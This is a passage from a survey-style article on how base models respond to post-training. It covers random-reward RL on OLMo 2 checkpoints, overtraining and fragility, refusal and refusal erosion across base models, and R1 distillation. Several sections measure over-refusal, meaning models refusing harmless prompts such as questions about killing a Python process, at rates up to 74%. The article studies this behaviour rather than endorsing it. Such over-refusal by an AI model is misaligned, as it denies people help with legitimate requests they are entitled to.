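The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens are the best evidence for this approach. Both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning, yet their best runs with correct rewards ended at 8.5% and 55%. The model had changed in some useful way that this score didn't measure. Other tests might have detected the change, because the score counts only the most likely answer to each question, and one checkpoint may already have produced more right answers among its less likely ones. Each checkpoint also had only four runs, too few for any difference to pass the usual significance test.

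The timing depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, post-training hardly improved the same model's arithmetic, but correct rewards raised its score from 3% to about 97% on questions about invented people and the cities they live in. On Python programming, it gained almost nothing until the middle of pretraining. In Olmo 3, correct rewards also began to work earlier in pretraining than random ones. In SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, correct rewards worked only at the last of four checkpoints, and random rewards didn't work at any of them.

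### How unstable the third stage is

The average gain from random rewards fell from +26.8 to −11.8 points within 8 billion tokens of mid-training. It exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, and at the last checkpoint random rewards lowered the average score. Even at the most favourable checkpoint, four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5% and the other four at 17.5% or less. Of the 96 random-reward runs started from mid-training checkpoints, 35 passed 50% at a scheduled test, but only 15 were still above 50% at the end.

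Mao and colleagues' curves for the three stages join the best run at each checkpoint, which hides much of the variation between runs. Thirty-eight billion tokens into mid-training, the best of eight random-reward runs reached 82%, while the average gain was 1.5 points. The contrast between pretraining and mid-training does hold up, because none of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or above. "Autodidactic" seems to describe something that occasionally happens to a mid-training checkpoint, not a settled property of it.

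The recipe may also suit mid-training checkpoints better than earlier ones. Mao and colleagues chose the learning rate and one other setting after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, all on mid-training checkpoints. Earlier checkpoints might have improved more with settings chosen on them.

The starting scores are also unreliable. Some checkpoints answer the question and then invent another one, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the next "Question:", the score of the checkpoint from the end of pretraining rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while that of the checkpoint from 5 billion tokens into mid-training rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. So a good part of the end-of-pretraining checkpoint's 79.5-point gain may come from learning to stop after its answer, which is useful but doesn't improve its arithmetic.

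Answer format also makes the gains from random rewards harder to interpret. All 15 runs that ended above 50% were graded by a lenient scorer that accepts the number in any layout. A strict scorer, which required the answer line requested in the prompt, gave 11 of them a score of zero. The lenient scorer is probably more accurate here. In one response, the model correctly worked out that a customer gets $60 in change but left out the required marker.

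### Reachability

Mao and colleagues want a measure of what a checkpoint could become, as opposed to what it does now. They call it *reachability* and define it as

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $\mathcal{A}$ is a training procedure from a permitted set, $B$ is the training budget, $U$ is the randomness in a run, and $J$ is the score on the task. Reachability is the highest average score that any permitted procedure could produce from this checkpoint within the budget. Nobody can try every procedure, but the average score from any one of them is a lower bound on reachability. Since the definition uses averages, the best score from eight runs doesn't estimate it.

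A procedure that rewards correct answers might teach the task instead of drawing out what the model already has. Mao and colleagues therefore restrict the permitted set to procedures that never use the answer key, and prove that training with random rewards qualifies. The proof compares two runs with identical coin tosses and sampling, where one researcher holds the right answer key and the other a wrong one. Because training never uses the key, both models write the same first answers, receive the same rewards and make the same update. The same is true at every later step, so the key can't have influenced the result.

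Even with this guarantee, the model can still learn from the questions and from its own answers, so an improvement doesn't prove that it already had the finished skill. Picking the best run afterwards also uses the answer key. Choosing among eight runs conveys at most three bits of information, but a single bit is enough to choose a good model over a useless one. The order of the stages is a finding from Mao and colleagues' experiments, and the proof doesn't establish it. They say that the gain from correct rewards must be at least as large as the gain from random ones, but their inequality covers only procedures that don't use the answer key, and training with correct rewards does use it.

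Mao and colleagues also calculate how rewards without information can change a model. As in Shao and colleagues' analysis, the average push on the weights is zero. Its spread is not zero, however, and for a group of $G$ answers it is

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{a_G}{G}\, F(\theta; x)$$

where $\hat{g}$ is the push, $a_G$ is a constant close to 1, and $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the model's probabilities react to small changes in its weights on question $x$. Random rewards thus jolt the model in random directions, and the model and the question determine the size and shape of the jolts. In practice the optimizer rescales each push using the history of earlier ones, so the updates needn't average exactly to zero.

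In a further experiment on the last mid-training checkpoint, Mao and colleagues replaced the word problems with strings of random tokens. When they kept the surrounding instruction to solve a maths problem, 16 of 32 runs changed the arithmetic score by more than 10 points, 4 of them upwards and 12 downwards. When they also removed the instruction, no run changed the score by that much, though the random strings in the two conditions came from slightly different vocabularies. An instruction to do mathematics seems to be enough to make the jolts affect the model's mathematical behaviour.

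### Identical answers, different learners

A later checkpoint might respond better simply because it writes better answers to learn from. Chen and colleagues' explanation of random rewards relies on this idea, since a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers that can earn a reward by luck. To separate the effect of the checkpoint being trained from the effect of the answers it learns from, Mao and colleagues saved answers written by two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets with the same coin tosses, using 16 runs for each combination.

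| Answers written by | Model trained | Score before (%) | Average after (%) | Best run (%) | Runs gaining over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 18.0 | 80.0 | 3 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 | 2 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 27.2 | 57.0 | 6 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. Both checkpoints were given the same right and wrong answers with the same rewards, so the quality of the answers can't explain why one gained more than the other. The source of the answers also seems to matter, since both checkpoints gained more from the mid-training set.

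Individual runs again varied widely around the averages. The 80% run is the most striking result in the experiment, but nine of the 16 runs in that row ended below their starting score. Mao and colleagues had specified six statistical tests in advance, and only one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. That test compared how much the two checkpoints' scores changed, in either direction, when both trained on the answers from the end of pretraining. The later, mid-training checkpoint changed by 13.6 points on average and the other by 1.8. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the later checkpoint is easier to change than that it is easier to improve.

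The comparison changes again with the scorer that stops at the next question. The pretraining checkpoint fell from 41.5% to 28.8% on its own answers and 21.2% on the others, while the mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to about 39% on both sets. By this measure, both models responded strongly but in opposite directions, and the mid-training model's average after training was still slightly below the pretraining model's starting score.

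### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report that longer pretraining can eventually make a model harder to post-train rather than easier. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo on conversations that Anthropic had collected for training assistants, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaging three runs.

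Springer and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model kept improving with more pretraining tokens until it was fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one with 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint with only 1.5 trillion. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*, though the drop was small. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo with up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model had trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,300 for the smaller model at its peak. A larger model may therefore need more tokens to reach the turning point.

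Their explanation is that a model becomes more fragile as pretraining goes on. To test this, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its fragility grows, but later its fragility grows faster. With more pretraining, the model's performance after noise is added therefore rises and then falls. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower learning rate reduced the harm, but the model sometimes learned less of the new task.

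Springer and colleagues also derive the turning point for a simplified two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time in order of their strength, $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$ With noise of scale $\gamma$ in a network of width $d$, learning feature $n$ changes the error of the noisy network by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Learning the feature removes $\sigma_n^2$ of error but also adds some, because the noise disrupts the new feature. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 2, learning a feature of strength 3 can lower the error by up to 3, while learning a feature of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. Once the network begins learning features that raise the error, more pretraining makes the noisy network worse.

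Some of this also applies to random rewards. If random rewards mostly perturb the weights, a more fragile model should change more when trained on them, and Mao and colleagues' later checkpoint did. But Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, and nobody has yet tested the connection directly.

### Tokens or learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so a later checkpoint of a single run has had both more tokens and a smaller learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the smaller learning rate makes the model fragile. Their explanation relies on *sharpness*, which measures how steeply the training error rises when the weights move away from their current values. In a simple, well-studied form of training, sharpness grows until it reaches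 about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. Halving the learning rate doubles that limit. A model that finishes pretraining at a very low rate can therefore settle in a sharp region, where a modest fine-tuning step does more damage. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this has not been definitively proven for large language models, but they cite several studies that point in this direction.

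They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates and compared them at points where they fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. Higher learning rates reduced the models' general ability more and moved their internal representations further from those of the base model. Two people could thus apply what looks like the same recipe and reach the same training loss but get different models if their learning rates differ.

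Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a learning rate that stayed constant after warm-up. These models did consistently better after SFT than models pretrained with the usual decay, even where the decayed models had been ahead before SFT. A developer who picks a learning rate schedule by its pretraining score may therefore pick one that does worse after fine-tuning.

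Token count probably still matters. To control for the learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained a separate small model for each token budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of token count from that of the learning rate.

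### What else changes along a run

Successive checkpoints of a model have the same architecture and tokenizer, so neither can explain differences between them, but the amount of text, the kind of text and the learning rate often change together. In OLMo 2 these change most abruptly at the start of mid-training, which is where random rewards begin to help. The average gain jumped from 4.3 to 26.8 points over the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Those tokens added only about 0.1% to the text the model had already trained on, so their number is an unlikely cause. The remaining explanations are chance, the new learning-rate schedule and the new data. The data included the GSM8K training problems and other material in the same style, which closely resembles the arithmetic word problems in the experiment. The test problems were new to the model, but it may well have become used to problems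 of that type.

The earlier change, between 462 and 839 billion tokens, is easier to attribute to the amount of training, because it happened in the middle of a long stretch on one broad, web-heavy corpus. It also rests on four runs per checkpoint, and the gains from correct rewards varied a good deal even late in pretraining. At 3,440 billion tokens, three of the four runs ended at 20% or below, while at 3,532 billion all four ended above 75%.

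To separate the effects of the new data and the learning rate at the start of mid-training, one could continue OLMo 2 from the end of pretraining in two branches with the same learning-rate schedule, one on the mid-training data and one on the old web mix. If random rewards then helped only the branch trained on the mid-training data, the learning rate could not be the whole explanation.

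## Does the same safety training produce the same refusals in every base model?

For plainly harmful requests, the same safety data produces much the same result in most of the base models that researchers have tried. This seems unsurprising, because developers teach refusal directly, by fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, and even a weak model can learn to write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Base models differ more in how many harmless requests they also start refusing, and in how much of their refusal behaviour remains after the next stage of post-training.

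### How researchers count refusals

A well-behaved assistant refuses to explain how to kill a neighbour but will explain how to kill a Python process. Refusing the second request because it resembles the first is called over-refusal. AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful instructions, tests whether a model refuses when it should. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful ones, all written by hand. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which a language model generated and other models checked. Researchers mostly use its hard subset of about 1,300 prompts, chosen because models often refuse them.

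Researchers then have to decide whether each response is a refusal. The usual method for AdvBench is to search the start of the response for phrases such as "I cannot". Other researchers use a classifier or ask a language model to judge. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), people counted 74% of one fine-tuned model's responses to the harmless XSTest prompts as proper answers. Three automatic methods gave figures of 71%, 79% and 81% for the same responses. The figures differ because some responses sound helpful but withhold what the user asked for. A ten-point difference between base models in two papers may therefore come entirely from the judging method, so comparisons within one study are much more reliable.

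### One set of safety data on several base models

Kim and Kim tested which part of a refusal causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using identical settings, on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. A typical refusal in safety data opens with a stock apology and then explains what is wrong with the request. One version of the data kept both parts, another kept only the apology and a third kept only the explanation.

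| Base model | AdvBench refused (%), apology and explanation | AdvBench refused (%), explanation only | Harmless prompts refused (%), apology and explanation | Harmless prompts refused (%), explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 98 | 60 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | 100 | 52 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 | 97 | 53 | 29 |

The harmless prompts come from XSTest and a similar set called OKTest, and the judge counted evasive answers as refusals. All four models learned to refuse nearly everything in AdvBench. When trained on the full refusals, they also refused about half of the harmless prompts. Removing the apology cut over-refusal in every model, by 20 to 25 points. This recipe effect is at least four times the interaction between recipe and base model, which is at most 5 points. The 12-point gap between Llama and Mistral in the fourth column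 is harder to judge because the table shows no spread over repeated runs.

One comparison changed direction across base models. Training on the apology alone produced slightly less over-refusal than training on the full refusal in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but 5 points more in Qwen. When GPT-5.1 judged the same models, apology-only training produced 1 point less over-refusal in Qwen too, so the reversal was probably an artefact of the first judge.

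Kim and Kim also tried replacing fine-tuning with five worked examples in the prompt, two of them about harmful requests. The Llama and Mistral base models then refused 94% to 100% of AdvBench requests. Both models must already have been able to tell harmful instructions from ordinary ones after pretraining, and the examples showed them how to respond. As with fine-tuning, examples without the apology led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. Kim and Kim left Qwen out of this test because its base model often stopped before giving an answer.

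For plainly harmful requests, the post-training recipe matters far more than which of these base models it is applied to. The developer's own instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one test, while none of Kim and Kim's versions of the same base complied with more than 8%.

### Where the safety data says nothing

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied hedging, used a wider range of model sizes and several kinds of data. They wrote training examples for requests that look harmful but are not, with responses that answer the safe reading of the question and decline the dangerous one. They then fine-tuned five base models on four datasets. Two had 12,000 examples each, one from the Tülu 3 SFT data and the other from OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The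 other two were the same sets with 1,300 of the new examples added to each.

Their measure is the "useful safety rate". For a harmful prompt, a response counts as good if it refuses or helps only with a safe part of the request. For a harmless prompt, it counts as good if it answers the whole request or the safe part. The harmless prompts here are the group's own test set, which is harder than XSTest.

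| Base model | Harmful prompts (AdvBench), Tülu 3 | Harmful prompts (AdvBench), OpenThoughts | Harmless prompts, Tülu 3 | Harmless prompts, Tülu 3 plus new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99.2 | 66.9 | 70.1 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.2 | 43.3 | 66.4 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 99.8 | 29.2 | 69.6 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 32.3 | 65.5 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 17.1 | 57.4 | 98.8 |

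The new examples improved every model's handling of harmless prompts, by amounts ranging from 25.5 points for the smallest Qwen to 41.5 for the larger Llama. Most of that variation comes from the models' starting scores, since they all finished between 95% and 100%.

The first two columns of scores are more informative about the base models. All five scored at least 99% on AdvBench after training on the Tülu data, but between 17% and 67% after training on the reasoning data, OpenThoughts. *FalseReject* treats both collections as general-purpose data, but evidently only the Tülu mixture teaches models to refuse. The base models differed widely only when the recipe didn't cover harmful requests, which fits Google DeepMind's hypothesis that a model falls back on pretraining where the fine-tuning data leaves a behaviour open.

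The fallback need not be a matter of what the models read in pretraining, though. The scores fall roughly in order of size, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model may simply be less able to carry out a harmful request. Adding 1,300 of the group's reasoning examples to OpenThoughts removed the differences again, with every model scoring at least 97.7%. (The table also includes OR-Bench, but the figures for the two smallest models are identical in both Tülu mixtures, which looks like a copying error.)

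### Equal safety, unequal over-refusal

Lu, Xu and colleagues at Huawei (2026) found a clearer difference between two base models of similar size. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on the same 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, with four passes over the data for each model. A classifier judged 95% of Qwen's responses to harmful prompts safe and 93% of Llama's. But on OR-Bench, Qwen refused 66% of the harmless prompts and Llama refused 41%. Llama also refused fewer harmless prompts on each of the four other tests, by 2 to 13 percentage points.

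The two models also responded differently to extra data. When the researchers added the harmless XSTest prompts with helpful answers to the training set, Qwen's refusal rate on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 47%, while Llama's stayed at 41%. Testing only Qwen would not have shown that this remedy doesn't help Llama, at least on this benchmark.

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 over-refused least on OR-Bench, at 28%, but only 72% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe. It also trained for three passes, while the others trained for four. A low over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmful prompts, because a model that rarely refuses anything will also score well.

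The Huawei group traces over-refusal to the starting model. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse a harmful prompt $x$. To a first approximation, the effect on another prompt $x'$ depends on

$$K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$$

where $z$ is the list of scores the model gives to possible next tokens and $\nabla_\theta z$ describes how those scores change with each weight. $K$ is large when the same weights govern the response to both prompts, so that an adjustment for one also affects the other. The group sampled 25 harmful and 25 harmless-but-alarming prompts and found that $K$ between the two kinds was high and stayed high throughout fine-tuning. Learning to refuse requests about killing people thus also raises the probability of refusing questions about killing processes. They conclude that pretraining leaves the two kinds of request too closely linked.

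To test this, they added a stage before the safety training that pushed apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. With this stage, over-refusal on OR-Bench after safety training fell from 66% to 29% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 41% to 15% in Llama 3 8B, while safety on harmful prompts dropped by only 1 or 2 points. The safety training itself was unchanged, so the difference must come from the altered starting model. But the added stage trained on labelled examples of both kinds of prompt, so it may have taught the models the distinction rather than shown that they lacked it. They also did not compare $K$ across base models, so it is unclear whether Qwen over-refuses more than Llama because its two kinds of prompt are more closely linked.

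The wording of refusals in the training data also affects over-refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation-only refusal, Llama's over-refusal rose from 35% to 55%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. A fixed opening seems to make it easier for a model to associate the whole response with an alarming word. The link between harmful and harmless prompts comes from the base model, and the form of the refusals affects how much over-refusal that link produces after fine-tuning.

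### When the recipe uses the model's own refusals

Some safety recipes train each model on its own refusals instead of a fixed set. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that refuses to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answers ordinary questions about politics. They told the target model to refuse a large collection of requests, then fine-tuned it on the refusals that a classifier accepted. In one version, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B refused 9.5% of the manipulative requests before training and 84.8% after four passes. Its over-refusal on XSTest also rose from 2% to 74%, so it had learned to refuse much more than intended.

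They also ran some of these experiments on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distillation of Qwen, and caution that absolute results depend on the model. This comparison is weak evidence about pretraining, because both models had already gone through their developers' post-training. The recipe also makes any comparison harder to interpret, because it has each model write its own refusals, so applying it to a new model changes the training data as well as the starting point.

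The source of the data matters a good deal in these experiments. To limit over-refusal, López-Ávila and colleagues added helpful answers to the training mixture. With answers taken from an outside collection, the model refused 15.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. With answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself to nearly the same questions, it refused 5.2%. (The second set had also passed a check by the classifier, so authorship may not be the only reason.)

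### Six endings to one pretraining run

Models such as Llama and Qwen differ in many ways. To avoid these differences, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (*Similar Models Learn Differently*, 2026) split a single pretraining run into branches that differed only in the pretraining data that came next, then post-trained all the branches identically.

They started from a copy of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saved after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They continued it in six ways, each for 500 million tokens, or about 1% of what the model had already read. This final window contained one of the following:

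- general web text
- web text that had gone through a different quality filter
- "normative" text about how AI models ought to behave, from sources such as OpenAI's published model specification, discussions of alignment and surveys of people's values
- safety text, made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those drafts
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

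All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 instruction examples and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The refusal training came from some of the SFT examples, and neither the window nor the DPO data was meant to teach refusal.

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests on average over three tests and the safety branch 88.2%. The safety text had not made the model any more inclined to refuse. DPO then reduced refusal in both, a side effect of training the models to prefer more helpful responses. Lu and colleagues call the loss *refusal erosion*. If $R_b(\theta)$ is the share of prompts in test $b$ that model $\theta$ refuses, the erosion for branch $c$ is

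$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{DPO}})$$

and the *protection* that a branch enjoys compared with the web branch is

$$P_b(c) = E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c)$$

Positive protection means that the branch lost less refusal than the web branch did. The averages over three seeds were as follows, in percentage points:

| Test | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Protection |
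|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

BeaverTails is another set of harmful requests. Lu and colleagues removed the prompts it shared with the sources of the safety text.

Subtracting these losses from the scores after SFT gives 57.3% refusal at the end of DPO for the web branch and 64.2% for the safety branch. Those endpoints differ by 6.9 points, but the protection is 8.2 points because the safety branch started DPO 1.3 points behind. In the table of base models and recipes, the protection is the interaction between the final window and DPO, which is easy to miss because the two rows were almost equal when DPO began.

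Lu and colleagues describe the branches as closely matched after SFT, but this needs some qualification. A model this early in pretraining can do very little, and both branches scored about 25% on MMLU after DPO, the score expected from guessing among four options. Their equal scores are therefore weak evidence of equal abilities. Refusal rates after SFT also differed somewhat. No branch differed significantly from the safety branch in a pairwise test, but a test across all six gave an F statistic of 3.3, above the usual 5% threshold of about 3.1 for six groups of three runs. The differences were small, however, and the web branch's slight lead can't explain why it finished behind.

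### What the final window has to contain

Not all extra training made refusal last longer. The filtered web text and the mathematical text didn't help, and the normative text helped slightly on AdvBench and XSTest but hurt on BeaverTails. The normative text contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so seeing more of those phrases probably isn't why the safety branch kept its refusals.

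The synthetic educational text complicates the claim that safety content is what matters. It gave strong protection on XSTest, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench, and after DPO the branch's overall refusal did not differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). Lu and colleagues call this a partial effect. The study does not explain why synthetic educational text would protect refusal.

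Continued pretraining also had some effect by itself. When the researchers skipped the final window and applied SFT and DPO directly to the 49-billion-token checkpoint, that checkpoint lost 37.8 points of refusal, while the web branch lost 32.2.

Two further branches were trained on a window of filtered web text and a window of safety text, in opposite orders, to check whether the safety text has to come last. The branch trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. The branch trained on it first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7. Both were trained on the same text in the same amounts, so 500 million tokens of ordinary web text were enough to remove most or all of the benefit.

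The three seeds capture chance variation in SFT, DPO and testing but not in pretraining, because each window was a single continuation of pretraining. The safety corpus has only 219 million tokens, so the original safety branch was trained on it about 2.3 times over. As a partial check, a second branch was trained on it once. This branch kept nearly all of the protection on AdvBench and XSTest and somewhat less on BeaverTails.

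### Other recipes and another model family

DPO on UltraFeedback rewards helpful responses, which may directly discourage refusal. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic does not have this bias. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding exact answers. Both branches went from almost no correct answers to about 59%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On the Countdown game, both reached about 40% accuracy, and refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch.

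The gap also remained when the preference data was changed to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The branches lost 9.1 and 6.8 points. These losses were smaller partly because this run was much shorter.

Lu and colleagues also tested a second model family, Pythia, a set of open models from EleutherAI, again with 1 billion parameters and about 50 billion tokens of earlier pretraining. Under DPO, the web version fell 25.3 points from 84.3%, and the safety version fell 10.5 points from 79.6%. They treat Pythia as supporting evidence because the two versions started at different levels, but the safety version still went from almost 5 points behind to 10 points ahead.

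### How large the window has to be

The same 500 million tokens gave less protection later in pretraining. At 49 billion tokens, when they equaled about 1% of earlier training, the protection was 9.1 points (slightly more than in the table because this analysis kept the overlapping prompts). At 504 billion tokens it fell to 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so there may have been no protection at all. At 4 trillion tokens, near the end of OLMo 2's pretraining, it was about 0.5 points.

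A model trained on 4 trillion tokens differs from an early checkpoint in more than the relative size of the window. It refused almost everything in AdvBench even after DPO, so there was little erosion to measure. Lu and colleagues therefore also kept the starting point at 49 billion tokens and shrank the window. The protection was still clear with a window of 50 million tokens, but close to zero with 5 million. This suggests that the fading depends on the size of the window relative to earlier training, at least for this small model.

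Olmo 3's mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens is about 1.7% of the 5.9 trillion tokens that came before it, a larger share than the windows that worked in this experiment. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a window of that relative size on a fully pretrained model, which is the case developers would most want to know about.

### What survives is refusal in general

The final window preserved over-refusal at least as well as it preserved refusal of harmful requests. In the erosion comparison on OR-Bench, the safety branch kept more of its refusals than the web branch, by 13.5 points on the hard harmless prompts and 11.3 points on the harmful ones. On AdvBench, the difference was 3.1 points. A harmful-content classifier detected at most a weak difference between the branches' responses. In Pythia, the two versions over-refused equally, so this side effect may not be inevitable.

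The researchers could not explain how the window has its effect. DPO changed the weights of the two branches by almost exactly the same amount, so smaller weight changes do not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. The branches also did not differ cleanly along the internal direction that earlier work had linked to refusal. The researchers conjecture that refusals backed by reasoning about harm are harder to erode than stock phrases, which is plausible but untested.

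Whatever the mechanism, two checkpoints can give nearly the same answers before a recipe is applied and diverge under it. Two of Mao and colleagues' OLMo 2 checkpoints also showed this pattern on arithmetic, but they were hundreds of billions of tokens apart, whereas Lu and colleagues' branches differed by half a billion. Behaviour after SFT is therefore a poor predictor of the next stage's effect, and comparing base models only after SFT can miss a real difference between them.

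Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report the data a model was trained on last, alongside its scores. Developers choosing between two checkpoints could also give each a short run of the planned post-training and measure what it loses. After the Chatbot Arena run, which lasted only about 160 steps, the safety branch had kept 2.3 points more of its refusal than the web branch, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds.

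## Does reasoning copied from one teacher take equally well in different base models?

In reinforcement learning, each model learns from answers it wrote itself, so two base models given the same recipe never train on exactly the same text. In distillation, researchers can fine-tune several students on the same set of a teacher's answers, so if one student ends up better than another, better examples can't be the reason. The students may still learn different things from those answers, because a solution close to what one model would have written can be very unlike what another would write.

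### DeepSeek's six students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six student models distilled from R1. It trained them all on the same 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of which were worked reasoning, and applied no reinforcement learning afterwards. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists the starting models and final scores. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

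| Starting model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.9 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 94.5 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are the only students close in size. Qwen finished 3.7 points ahead on MATH-500 and 5.1 ahead on AIME, Llama finished 2 points ahead on programming, and they tied on science. This is roughly what one would expect, since Qwen had extra mathematics in pretraining and Llama did not. The two largest students are hard to compare because the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters and Meta had already trained it as an assistant.

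The 5.1-point AIME gap is small, about one and a half of the test's 30 problems. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated single runs of the 32-billion-parameter student on the same exam scored from 60% to 80%. DeepSeek averaged 64 answers per question, which removes most of that noise, but as far as its table shows, it trained each student only once. It also used different learning rates, 8×10⁻⁵ for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 5×10⁻⁵ for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

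The table has no scores from before distillation. Measurements by other groups suggest that on MATH-500 the Llama gained far more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math 7B scores 64.3% before distillation and 94.1% after, a gain of about 30 points. The highest starting score among the studies above for the Llama 3.1 8B base was 20.8%, in *OctoThinker*, which puts its gain near 68. But the Llama also had more room to improve. Distillation removed about 83% of Qwen's initial errors and 86% of Llama's, so by that measure the same file took about equally well in both. (The starting scores come from different groups with different prompts, and Qwen's in particular moves a lot with the prompt.)

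The Llama figure is remarkable next to the reinforcement learning results. Zeng and colleagues' recipe added between 2 and 9 points to the same base model on the same test, depending on how one measures the starting score. DeepSeek similarly found that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME for models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, because their answers grew longer and fell into repetition. The gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters and up. In the *Sober Look* measurements, distillation raised even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-Math from 11.3% to 28.7% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning did work on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but it reached 47.0% on that exam, compared with 72.6% for distillation.

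Size is only part of the explanation, since DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math 7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Still, a base model that responds badly to one recipe can respond very well to another. But 800,000 worked samples can teach a good deal of new mathematics, so a large gain from distillation is weaker evidence about what the base model had already learned.

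### Eleven teachers and five students

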